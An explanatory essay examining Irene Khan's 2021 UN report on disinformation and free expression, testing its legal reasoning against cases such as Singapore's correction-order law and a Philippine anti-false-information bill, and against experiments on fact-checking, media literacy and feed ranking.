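# Irene Khan's 2021 UN report on disinformation and freedom of expression

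## What the report is and the law it relies on

In April 2021 Irene Khan, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, published a twenty-page report on disinformation (A/HRC/47/25). It covers what governments and social media companies may and should do about false information that people spread on purpose. By then many governments had passed laws against "fake news", many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the large platforms had written their own rules. Khan found both kinds of response inadequate and often harmful.

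Khan (2021) states her central claim in the conclusions of *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*. She denies that free speech is to blame for the spread of lies, and calls the right to it "the objective and the means" of fighting them. The right is the objective if lies do their damage by making people less able to find things out and make up their own minds, so that a government which censors to fight lies adds to the same damage. Khan can argue this from law. Calling the right the means is a prediction that a free press, open official records and an educated public will reduce falsehood in practice. That prediction needs evidence, and Khan offers less support for it. She writes that disinformation tends to thrive where states constrain rights and the media are weak, but cites no study for this, and the pattern could also arise because governments that censor tend to lie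 as well.

### The office and its powers

The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected member states, appoints independent experts to report on particular subjects or countries. These experts are not UN staff, receive no pay from the UN and serve for six years at most, according to *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations and conduct studies. The Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, created the free-expression post in 1993, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications* (2026). To fill the post, a panel of five, one from each UN regional group, interviews candidates and recommends names. The Council's president then proposes one candidate,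 and the Council approves the choice.

Khan, a Bangladeshi lawyer, led Amnesty International from 2001 to 2009 and the International Development Law Organization, an intergovernmental body that promotes the rule of law, from 2012 to 2019, according to the Graduate Institute's *Irene Khan*. She held the UN post from 1 August 2020 until August 2026, when she became Bangladesh's ambassador to the UN. On 8 July 2026 the Council appointed Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, a Mexican lawyer and former director of the free-expression organisation Artículo 19, to succeed her for a three-year term, according to Cuarto Poder's *Celebran designación de Maldonado en ONU*.

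The Special Rapporteur must report every year to the Council and the UN General Assembly, according to IMS, a Danish organisation that supports independent media. The Council uses these reports as a basis for discussion, and its member states may then adopt a resolution on the subject. Khan's report faced stiff competition for their attention, because the Council considered more than 60 reports at its June and July 2021 session, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 47th session of the Human Rights Council* (2021).

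Neither the report nor a resolution binds a state. *The Human Rights Council*, a practical guide by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland, says that resolutions contain political commitments without legal force, and a rapporteur's report is one expert's reading of the law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a binding treaty, but only for the states that have joined it. The legal weight of Khan's conclusions therefore depends on how sound her reading of the Covenant is. A judge who finds it sound can use it, while a government that dislikes it can keep its policies unchanged, though doing so brings some political harm.

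### How Khan gathered her evidence

Khan began with a public call for submissions in English, French or Spanish, due by 15 February 2021, according to Power Law Africa's *Call for comment*. The report is dated 13 April, about eight weeks later. In that time she drew on 128 submissions, of which 119 (93 per cent) came from civil society organisations and academic bodies, and three each from international organisations, states and companies. She also held online consultations and met diplomats, company staff and experts.

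Some submissions had already reached conclusions close to Khan's. ARTICLE 19 warned that relying too heavily on restrictive laws instead of positive policies would erode free expression online. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a digital-rights group, criticised short-sighted responses by states and platforms. Donovan, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2021), in *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur*, instead emphasised the threat that disinformation itself poses to freedom of expression when it spreads at scale. Research centres at Oxford and New York University reported that only a small proportion of people are exposed to disinformation at all, which is hard to reconcile with alarm about it.

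The imbalance in submissions probably matters far more for Khan's findings about causes than for her legal findings, which anyone can check against the treaty. Press-freedom groups count jailed reporters, and her figure of at least 34 journalists in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020, against one in 2012, comes from the Committee to Protect Journalists. Such groups are much less likely to know of, or look for, cases in which a law stopped a dangerous rumour. Governments could have reported such cases, but only three sent submissions. Her findings about the platforms are weak because of a lack of data. Khan writes that people "largely" credit algorithms and targeted advertising with driving users towards extremist content, and the example she cites in the footnote is a submission from Vodafone, a telephone company.

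Khan presents the report as the start of a dialogue and says it is not comprehensive. It leaves out campaigns that states direct at people in other countries.

### What counts as disinformation

Disinformation has no generally accepted definition. Khan argues that this is because nobody can draw a clear line between fact and falsehood, or between intending harm and not intending it. Opinion, satire and uncertain knowledge are hard to classify as true or false. People also use the label "fake news" to discredit accurate reporting, which makes the choice of definition political.

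Khan compares several attempts to define disinformation. One comes from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, and another from the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, whose report two UN agencies published. The researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan developed a third, the "information disorder" framework, for the Council of Europe. Khan's own definition differs from all of them.

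| Definition of disinformation | Content | Speaker's purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (2018) | Verifiably false or misleading | Economic gain, or deceiving the public | Possible public harm |
| Broadband Commission (2020) | False or misleading | Irrelevant | Potential consequences |
| Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) | False, and the speaker knows it | To cause harm | Any harm the speaker intends |
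| Khan (2021) | False | To cause harm | Serious social harm |

Wardle and Derakhshan also use "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread unintentionally and "malinformation" for genuine information that people share to hurt someone. Khan uses "misinformation" for spreading false information "unknowingly" and does not use "malinformation". She also mentions the researcher Camille François's approach, which looks at manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. It focuses more on online conduct than on whether a statement is true, and Facebook draws on it in its policies against coordinated networks of inauthentic accounts.

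The choice of definition affects how a health rumour is classified. Suppose a man who wants a vaccination campaign to collapse invents and posts a story that a measles vaccine makes children infertile. A neighbour believes it and forwards it word for word to the other parents at her daughter's school. In Khan's terms, he has spread disinformation and she has spread misinformation, although the messages are identical and hers may do more damage because the parents trust her. On the Broadband Commission's approach, both messages are disinformation. If the neighbour later learns the truth but keeps forwarding the story to wreck the campaign, the same message becomes disinformation in Khan's terms too.

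Now suppose that the man has nothing against vaccination and spreads the story to sell a herbal alternative. The European Commission's definition of disinformation covers him because it includes economic gain. Khan's definitions fit him badly. He knows that the story is false, so it is not misinformation, but he is after money, not the social harm that her definition of disinformation requires him to intend. This gap is odd, because elsewhere in the report she describes disinformation as a way of "making money by purposefully spreading lies". Treating harm that the seller foresees as harm that he intends could close the gap, but Khan does not do this.

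Khan's definition of disinformation works best as a limit on the state. A prosecutor who had to prove both intent and serious social harm could not convict a neighbour who shared a false claim without intending harm. The definition works less well for sorting posts on a platform, where a moderator sees the words but has to guess what the sender knew.

### Article 19 and the three-part test

Whichever label fits a message, the Covenant governs what a state may do about it. Article 19 protects freedom of opinion absolutely and freedom of expression subject to limits. Freedom of expression covers seeking, receiving and passing on information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. The article also places duties on states. In Khan's reading, they must publish information of public interest on their own initiative, promote a plurality of sources, and make sure that businesses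 do not interfere with freedom of expression.

A state may restrict expression only if it meets three conditions. First, the restriction must be set out in a law that is public and precise enough for people to know its scope and effect. A statute against "harmful false news" would leave people guessing what they may forward and let officials decide afterwards what was illegal. Khan treats such discretion as incompatible with the Covenant, however good its purpose.

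The restriction must also serve an aim that article 19 names: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. A restriction on the vaccine rumour meets this condition fairly easily because public health is on the list, but the state must do more than mention health in the preamble. It must show a close and concrete connection between the restriction and the protection of children's health.

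Most hard cases depend on the remaining requirement, that the restriction be necessary and proportionate. Khan asks how directly the speech causes the harm, how severe the harm is and how soon it will come. The state must then choose the least restrictive measure that would work. If doctors can answer the parents' fears at a school meeting, or the health ministry can publish its data on fertility, an order to delete the posts may be unnecessary, and a prison sentence for the neighbour would be far out of proportion. Khan considers criminal penalties disproportionate "in all but the most egregious cases".

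Speech on matters of public interest, including criticism of governments and the speech of politicians, has even stronger protection. Khan would still allow an election law to forbid falsehoods about the integrity of the vote (a false polling date, for example), provided that the ban is narrow and temporary and does not restrict political debate.

### Incitement to hatred

While article 19 permits restrictions, article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Khan notes that article 20(2) does not require criminal punishment or mention falsehood. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, and its counterpart for the treaty against racial discrimination both hold that bans on hate speech must still comply strictly with article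 19.

Khan relies on the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of UN guidelines, to decide when incitement is severe enough to be a crime. The guidelines list six factors: the context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. Suppose the inventor of the vaccine story changes it to say that doctors from a religious minority are poisoning children. A court would ask whether the two communities had clashed recently, whether he was a popular preacher or an unknown with a dozen followers, whether he meant to stir up hatred, and whether he told people to drive the doctors out or only sneered at them. It would also consider how many people the message reached and how likely they were to act on it. A false story that no one was likely to act on could fall short of the threshold. Truth is not among the six factors, so even a true story could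 meet the threshold if it was told to set a crowd on a minority.

Khan says only that the Rabat factors may offer a relevant framework for disinformation "in certain situations". When she sets out the law's three-part test, she leaves criminal penalties open for egregious cases in general, but her recommendations confine criminal law to egregious incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination. If children died because their parents believed the original vaccine story, her account of the test might allow a prosecution of the story's inventor, but her recommendations would not, because he incited nobody against anyone.

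### Two rules about falsehood

The rest of Khan's case against false-news laws relies on two rules. Freedom of expression applies to information and ideas "irrespective of the truth or falsehood of the content", and the prohibition of false information "is not in itself a legitimate aim". A government that wants to restrict a statement because it is false must therefore also identify the harm to one of the interests that article 19 names, and justify its measure as necessary to prevent that harm. Khan does not object to long-standing laws on, for example, financial fraud and consumer protection, because each deals with a specific injury that a falsehood causes.

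The rule about aims follows closely from article 19, whose list of permitted aims does not include truth. The rule about false content has weaker support when the speaker invented the falsehood. Khan cites the Human Rights Committee's 2011 general comment, its guidance on how to read article 19, and a 2005 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Salov v. Ukraine*. In the passage she quotes, the court protects discussing and spreading information received from elsewhere, even if it is strongly suspected to be untrue. That covers the neighbour who repeated the story, but not clearly the man who made it up, and the court was applying a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. His protection rests on the breadth of article 19, which covers information "of all kinds" and requires the state to justify any restriction. That may not be hard in a case as grave as his, because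 public health is a named aim, though the state would still need a clear law and a proportionate penalty.

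## The case against punishing false news, and what governments should do instead

### False-news laws

Many false-news laws fail the first condition of the three-part test, which requires laws to be clear. Khan finds that they ban "false", "fake" or "biased" statements without defining those words. Often they neither specify the harm at issue nor require proof that a particular statement caused it. A reporter who cannot tell whether an article is legal may decide not to publish it, so such a law can suppress accurate reporting even if no one is prosecuted.

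Egypt has tried journalists and human rights defenders for "false news" after they reported on the country's human rights record. In Bangladesh, the authorities detained cartoonists, bloggers and journalists under the Digital Security Act, and allegations of torture and death in custody followed. Khan would oppose even a clearly worded law if it imprisoned people for anything short of egregious incitement. She would also repeal criminal libel laws, which punish damage to a person's reputation.

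Some of these laws date from colonial rule. Zimbabwe's Supreme Court struck one down in 2000, followed by Uganda's Supreme Court in 2004 and Zambia's High Court in 2014. West Africa's regional court ordered the Gambia to repeal its offences of sedition, false news and criminal defamation. (Khan dates that ruling to 2016, though its reference number is from 2018.) Yet when Khan wrote in April 2021, at least 17 states had passed laws on pandemic-related false information within a year.

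No later figure is directly comparable to the 34 journalists in jail on "fake news" charges in 2020. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counts 330 journalists in prison on 1 December 2025, down from a record 384 a year earlier, but that total covers charges of every kind. About 61 per cent of the prisoners faced "anti-state" charges, such as terrorism or taking money from a foreign government.

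Governments still accuse journalists of publishing false news, often alongside a more serious charge. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports that Venezuela jailed the reporter Nakary Mena Ramos and a camera operator in April 2025 for "inciting hatred" and "publishing false news" after they covered rising crime. The Egyptian cartoonist Ashraf Omar, in prison since July 2024, is charged with both spreading false news and joining a terrorist group, according to CPJ. Repealing only the false-news laws might therefore free few of these people.

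None of this shows that false-news laws fail to reduce falsehood, and Khan cites no study comparing rumours before and after such a law. Her legal argument does not depend on one, because article 19 requires the government to show that its restriction is necessary. Good evidence that a law had stopped dangerous rumours would help a government show this.

### Shutdowns and forced removal

Several governments have gone further and switched off the internet. Belarus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Myanmar all did so just before or during elections in the two years before Khan's report, ostensibly to stop disinformation that could incite violence. Khan calls a shutdown inherently disproportionate because it blocks everything. It prevents voters from looking up polling stations and journalists from checking the rumours that prompted it. In 2020, an Indonesian court similarly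 found a shutdown in Papua and West Papua excessive and unnecessary.

Khan adds that shutdowns probably encourage rumours. This is plausible, but she cites no measurement of it. She does not discuss the hardest case for her view, a shutdown of a few hours in one town where false messages are setting off killings. Even then, a government would have to explain why a narrower measure would not work. WhatsApp, for example, has limited how many people a user can forward a message to at sensitive times.

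Internet shutdowns have become more common. Access Now's *Rising repression meets global resistance* counts 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, according to The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025*, although closer monitoring may account for part of the rise. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* reports that conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, so the total does not reliably show how often governments cut access over false news.

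A government can also make platforms do the censoring. Laws in Kenya, Pakistan and Russia give officials wide discretion to make platforms delete content that officials consider illegal, including "fake news". Platforms that refuse face heavy fines or blocking. Germany's Network Enforcement Act instead relied on users to report posts they believed broke certain provisions of the Criminal Code, and platforms had to remove the illegal ones quickly or risk a large fine.

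Khan objects to the incentives the German law created. A platform may be fined heavily for leaving an illegal post online but usually faces no penalty for deleting a lawful one, so a cautious company deletes whatever looks doubtful. She gives no figures for how many lawful posts are lost this way. The German law did not ban disinformation, but other governments cited it as a model for laws that did, and those laws lacked the courts and legal definitions behind the original. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German law. Khan recommends that courts, not companies, decide what is illegal, and that no state force a platform to remove speech that international law protects.

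### Singapore's law under the three-part test

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 is a good test of Khan's reasoning because its main tool is much milder than prison. A minister can declare online content false and order a correction notice beside it (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Singapore has not ratified the Covenant, according to CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, so article 19 does not bind it as a treaty. But Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2020) invoked article 19(3) to defend the Act, so it is fair to judge the Act by that standard.

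Suppose the neighbour who forwarded the measles vaccine story lives in Singapore, and the health minister orders her to attach a correction to her post.

Khan calls the Act's definition of falsehood circular. Under it, a statement is false if it is "false or misleading", wholly or in part, on its own or in context. The Permanent Mission of Singapore (2021) replied that the term comes from long-standing law and that published judgments show how courts apply it. Singapore has the better argument on the word "false", since laws on fraud and libel seldom define falsity either, and judges can still apply them. "Misleading in part" is more troublesome, because an article made up entirely of accurate sentences could qualify for what it omits. The infertility story is untrue, so it doesn't raise this problem. But someone who lists a vaccine's real side effects without saying how rare they are would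 have to guess whether the article counts as false.

The condition of a legitimate aim is harder for Singapore to meet. The International Commission of Jurists' *Legal Briefing* (2019) quotes the bill's stated purpose of preventing the electronic communication of "false statements of fact". That purpose alone would fail the condition, because Khan's rule is that suppressing falsehood is not a legitimate aim. But the Act also requires the minister to consider an order to be in the public interest. Its definition of public interest includes public health and security, which article 19 recognises, and public confidence in the government, which article 19 does not mention. The order to the neighbour meets the condition because it protects children's health. If a news site accused the ministry of hiding bad trial results, an order against it might protect little except the ministry's reputation.

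Singapore's defence is strongest on necessity. In a letter to Khan's predecessor, David Kaye, reproduced in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's reply to the Special Rapporteur* (2019), the government argued that it must be able to stop a falsehood going viral within hours, and that ordinary corrections seldom catch up. A correction order leaves the original post online, so readers see both versions and decide for themselves. The order makes no finding of criminal guilt. The recipient can challenge it before the minister and then in court, with a hearing possible as early as nine days after the challenge begins. The 2021 statement added that court fees are lower for individuals, that judges can also review the minister's decision on general administrative grounds, and that "the antidote to falsehoods is more speech and accurate information".

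Khan wrote that legislation in Malaysia and Singapore gave officials "unfettered discretion" without judicial oversight. As worded, this is wrong about Singapore. Her footnote cites Kaye's letter criticising the Singapore bill but not the government's reply. Singapore's law largely avoids the problem in Germany, where platforms have to guess what to remove, because the minister identifies the false statement.

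Other objections remain. The Online Citizen (2026), a news outlet that has itself received correction orders, points out that a publisher must comply first and then bear the burden of challenging the minister. It says that courts have deferred to the government and that litigation can cost too much to attempt. Ministers can also restrict a site's income by designating it a "declared online location", even if it has complied with earlier orders. On a statutory appeal, the court can cancel an order because the statement was true or not a statement of fact, but not because the correction was unnecessary. Nine days is slow during an election campaign, even if it is quick for a court. A correction order involves no finding of guilt, but the Act separately makes knowingly spreading certain harmful falsehoods a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

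Rumours spread fast, which is a good reason for fast corrections but a weak one for letting a minister decide what is false, especially when the statement concerns that minister's own department. A duty judge or an independent body could hear an urgent application from the health ministry and order the same notice within a day. Singapore does not explain in its replies why that would fail, so the Act probably does not use the least restrictive means available.

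### When the government spreads the falsehood

Khan begins her survey of state responses with governments that spread disinformation themselves. In Myanmar, a military unit calling itself the "Tatmadaw true news information team" posted doctored and mislabelled photographs about the Rohingya crisis until Facebook blocked its accounts in August 2018. Philippine state agents falsely brand activists, journalists and opponents as communists or terrorists, a practice known as "red-tagging" that exposes them to arrest or murder. During the pandemic, some officials gave out false infection and death figures. Khan argues that a state violates people's right to seek and receive information when it spreads such falsehoods while silencing other sources.

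Khan's recommendation to governments is stricter than her definition of disinformation. She recommends that states not make, sponsor, encourage or spread statements that they know or "should reasonably know to be false". The neighbour who forwards the vaccine story in good faith has spread only misinformation, and Khan would not punish her for failing to check. But a health minister who repeats it on television has breached the recommended duty even if he believes it, because his staff could have told him it was untrue. The difference is sensible because a ministry has experts and records, people act on its advice, and it has no freedom of expression of its own to weigh against the harm.

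The weakness is enforcement, because Khan names neither a body to investigate a ministry that lies nor a penalty for lying. The wording closely follows a non-binding 2017 joint declaration by four international experts on free expression.

### Does more speech work?

Khan's alternatives to punishing false news mostly concern who is able to speak and what they can find out. She reads article 19 as requiring governments to publish information and promote varied sources, and she also asks them to end impunity for attacks on journalists. She wants schools to teach media and digital literacy as part of the national curriculum, and older people to have access to it too. She also calls for better internet access in poorer countries, where many people depend on the few apps that their phone company lets them use free of data charges. Someone who has only a messaging app cannot easily check the vaccine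 rumour they receive on it against the ministry's figures on fertility.

Researchers have tested literacy lessons and fact-checks far more rigorously than the other measures on this list, because they can randomly assign people to receive them. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, showed people tips for spotting false news, modelled on a Facebook campaign, before asking them to rate headlines. The tips widened the gap between the perceived accuracy of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 per cent in a representative American sample and 17.5 per cent among highly educated Indians online. The gain was still measurable some weeks later in the United States but not in India, and a sample from a largely rural area of northern India showed no effect. The tips also made people slightly more doubtful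 of genuine news.

Sustained teaching looks more promising. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, reports a field experiment with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. The researchers worked with a state agency to give a randomly chosen group a four-month course on health misinformation. The pupils became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement persisted four months after the course. They also got better at judging political claims, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved as well. The course is much closer to what Khan recommends than a page of tips is, and it worked in the kind of place where the tips had failed.

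In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a false claim alone, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither. Across 22 fact-checks, the corrections reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims alone raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

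That is a large effect, but the experimenters showed the correction to everyone who needed it. Outside an experiment, parents who saw the vaccine rumour may never see the fact-check. Singapore's notices address this problem by attaching the correction to the rumour. The evidence on fact-checks therefore supports correcting people over jailing them, but it does not favour Khan's voluntary approach over a compulsory notice. People may not believe a notice from a minister they distrust, however. All three studies also mainly measure what people believe, and a government facing a riot or an epidemic will want to know what they do.

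### The Philippine bill

The Philippine House of Representatives passed the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act on 3 June 2026 by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions, according to Inquirer's *House approves anti-fake news bill on final reading* and CMFR's *How the anti-disinformation bill poses a danger to press freedom* (2026). The bill still needed Senate approval on 11 September, according to CIVICUS's *Responding to Disinformation Can't Mean Giving the Government a Mandate to Police* (2026), an interview with the Philippine civil liberties lawyer Josalee Deinla.

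It tests Khan's position more than the vague laws of 2020 do, because its main offence resembles her own definition of disinformation. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and also intended to cause verifiable public harm or a serious threat to national security. The neighbour would be safe, but the man who invented the vaccine story to wreck the campaign could go to prison for six to 12 years and be fined up to two million pesos (about US$32,500). Khan's recommendations would still rule out prosecuting him.

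Supporters say the bill targets troll farms, networks of automated accounts and foreign influence operations, and protects criticism, satire, journalism and academic work, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). The problem is real, and Deinla, who opposes the bill's criminal provisions, agrees that paid influencers and troll networks have become routine in Philippine politics. More speech is a weak answer to a thousand fake accounts, because readers cannot see that one client is paying for all of them.

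The other half of the bill addresses this more directly by requiring platforms to disclose sponsored content and publish transparency reports. Very large platforms could face penalties of up to 6 per cent of their annual Philippine revenue, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026). Deinla argues that if disclosure, labelling and reduced reach can protect the public, the state must explain why it also needs to jail speakers for up to 12 years. This is the necessity condition of article 19, and the safeguards for journalists and satirists do not satisfy it. Her claim that the platforms' burden is the lightest in the bill is less convincing, given the size of the possible fines.

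The bill is also more loosely drafted than its main offence suggests. Alongside "disinformation", it defines "false information" as any demonstrably false statement presented as fact, and Deinla says the prohibited acts draw on both terms, so an accused person cannot tell which one applies. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines false information bill open to abuse* (2026) likewise warns that a government could use the vague wording to silence critics. CMFR, a Philippine press-freedom group, reports that critics say courts could increase the sentence if the offender is a "media personality". A Senate version would create a council, made up mostly of executive agencies, that could order content removed within 48 hours. Singapore's officials can act as quickly, but they prefer to leave the original post online.

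The bill would put citizens at far more risk than the government. Agencies would have to correct their own erroneous or misleading statements within a reasonable time, but Deinla finds no penalty for agencies that fail to do so. Khan, by contrast, places the stricter duty on the state.

*Regulasyon sa social media at AI sa eleksyon, aprubado na sa komite* (Radyo Pilipinas, 27 November 2026) reported that a House committee had approved a separate bill to regulate social media and artificial intelligence in elections. Khan's exception for election rules could cover a ban on faked voting instructions during the campaign, but not a ban on all false claims about a candidate.

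## The case for changing how platforms work

Khan wants social media companies to change the system that determines how many people see a false post. Punishing speakers does not change this system, whose faults she traces to how the companies make money.

### From advertising to reach

Advertisers pay the large platforms for users' attention, so a platform earns more the longer people stay. It also records what they read, search for and share, which lets advertisers choose whom to reach. Ranking systems favour whatever is likely to keep each user on the site. Sensational material does this well, and Khan argues that sensational falsehoods therefore spread further than they otherwise would.

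Suppose a man makes up a story about the measles vaccine and posts it publicly. Worried parents stop to read it, and angry doctors reply that it is false. A system that treats every reply as a sign of interest will show the story to more parents, partly because the doctors replied. Someone selling a herbal alternative can then pay to advertise to people whose activity suggests they have young children.

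Khan thinks better content moderation is not enough. She calls the platforms' labels, warnings, removals and fact-checks generally positive but reactive. Deleting a vaccine rumour leaves in place a ranking system that may promote the next alarming one. Automated filters also miss context, so stricter moderation removes more lawful posts by mistake. Reducing the extra reach a platform gives a post is milder than removing it, because the author can still publish it and followers can still find it. Khan cautiously supports laws that would do this, provided they are precise and suppress only "undue reach".

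Khan's account fits public feeds much better than private messages. The neighbour, not a ranking system, chose which parents to forward the vaccine story to. *Freedom of expression and elections in the digital age* (Khan, 2025) reports that WhatsApp was the preferred channel for electoral disinformation in Zimbabwe, and that India's ruling party ran at least five million WhatsApp groups. Changing how feeds rank posts would have little effect in either case.

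Two claims in the 2021 report are also in tension. Khan calls disinformation a consequence of social crises and lost trust, and warns against blaming technology alone, but in her recommendations she writes that the advertising model "drives the information disorder". She could justify most of what she asks of companies with the more modest claim that ranking makes an existing problem worse.

### What the experiments measured

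Khan concedes that disinformation is a small part of all information and that few people seem to encounter it. She maintains that the harm is still real, and that more than 100 submissions gave concrete examples. Both can be true, since a rumour that reaches 200 people in one town can start a riot. But examples of harm cannot show that platforms' ranking of content spread the disinformation.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, published in *Nature*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argued that public debate exaggerated how much false and inflammatory content the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible for it, and how much social media causes wider social problems. They described exposure as concentrated in a small fringe already motivated to look for such content, but still wanted to hold platforms accountable for what that fringe sees. They also called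 for more research outside the United States and Western Europe.

The study that comes closest to measuring falsehood partly contradicts Khan. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months around the 2020 US election, these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users with the normal ranking did, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta, which owns both platforms, had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the normal ranking may have shown less content from untrustworthy sources than usual. If so, the result shows that a company can choose to reduce the reach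 of unreliable sources. That supports Khan's case for reform, though the result also weakens her description of how ranking usually works.

More recent experiments found clearer effects, but they measured hostility or political leaning. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the newest posts, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. This finding supports Khan's view that holding people's attention differs from giving them what they want.

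In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility change how people feel about the other party. They built a browser tool that reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified the posts, and the tool moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of them made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The effect was small, but the experiment lasted only ten days.

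*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment conducted in 2023. Moving users from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one made their views more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Moving users the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following the activist accounts that the algorithm had led them to. A right to switch off algorithmic ranking may therefore do little to reverse its effects on people who have used it for years.

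Together, the experiments give good evidence that ranking can increase hostility and shift opinions, and much weaker evidence that it favours falsehood as such. All took place in the United States, but Khan worries most about countries where platforms spend little on moderation.

Her own later evidence has the same gap. She cites a Global Witness study from before Germany's 2025 election, which found that 78 per cent of the political content TikTok recommended, and 64 per cent on X, supported the far-right AfD, then polling below 25 per cent. The study did not measure whether the posts were false, and comparing these shares with polls cannot show how much of the difference came from ranking and how much from AfD supporters posting more.

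### Recommendations and freedom of opinion

Khan also makes a legal argument that applies whether or not a post is false. The Covenant protects opinion absolutely, and she reads that protection as covering how people form opinions as well as the opinions they hold. The commentary on the Covenant that she cites counts indoctrination, "brainwashing" and manipulation with drugs as violations. Khan considers the digital equivalent to be influencing people without their knowledge or consent, for example through platform recommendations or microtargeting (aiming messages at narrow groups chosen from data about them).

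Two lawyers supplied much of this argument. Alegre (2017), in *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, describes three protections: people may keep their thoughts private, and nobody may manipulate those thoughts or punish people for them. She cites a 2015 Cambridge University study in which researchers learned more about users' personalities from their Facebook likes than close friends and family knew. Aswad (2020), in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human*, examined the Covenant's text and drafting history and found the same three protections. Both note that courts have said very little about the subject.

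Aswad is more cautious than Khan and concludes that the platforms' business models "may infringe" freedom of opinion. In a passage that Khan quotes in a footnote, Aswad finds a violation only when deliberate, non-consensual influence overwhelms a person's mental autonomy or manipulates their reasoning. In her main text, Khan omits this threshold and writes that the techniques "contravene" freedom of opinion. Later in the report she makes a weaker claim, that data collection and targeted advertising "may violate" it.

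The choice of verb matters because no benefit can justify breaching an absolute right. If a recommendation that nobody agreed to breaches the right, a feed that promotes the health ministry's vaccine advice is as unlawful as one that promotes the infertility story. The claim would also apply far beyond platforms, for example to newspaper editors, who choose the front page without asking readers. Khan herself accepts that being open to many influences is part of a person's autonomy.

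Khan can answer part of this objection with her test of knowledge and consent. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page and knows that an editor chose it. A mother reading her feed cannot tell that a vaccine story is there because she lingered over a post about fertility last week, and her neighbour may see something different. Hidden, personal influence is harder to notice and resist, which is a reason for concern but does not show that every such recommendation manipulates someone.

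*Freedom of thought is under threat*, a critical article in The Conversation, warns that activists could use an absolute right to freedom of thought to silence opponents by calling their speech manipulation. Governments could do the same, which is a serious problem for Khan's argument. If an official bans an opposition campaign as false, the ban must pass the three-part test, but the official could claim that no test applies by calling the campaign a violation of voters' freedom of opinion.

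Defenders reply that an absolute right need not be a broad one. *Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right* holds that not every influence on people's thinking violates the right. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish which influences do. Alegre asked in 2017 when persuasion becomes manipulation, and in 2020 Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* was still calling on scholars, courts and regulators to find the dividing line. Aswad's threshold is the better starting point because it is based on what the influence does to a person's reasoning.

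Khan's remedies suggest that she does not fully rely on her stronger claim. She asks companies to let users opt in to advertising, which would supply the missing consent if people understand what they are agreeing to, though Alegre doubts that they can. She asks for less on ranking, where she wants companies to explain their systems, show diverse viewpoints by default and let users adjust the settings. A user who never opens the settings would still receive recommendations without having agreed to them. If those recommendations breached an absolute right, Khan would have to demand that companies switch them off until the user asked for them.

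### What companies should do

The Covenant binds states, so Khan bases her demands of companies on the 31 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. The main tool for this is human rights due diligence. A platform planning to change its ranking would first study whether the change might spread dangerous health rumours, then reduce the risk, check the results and offer a remedy to people it had harmed.

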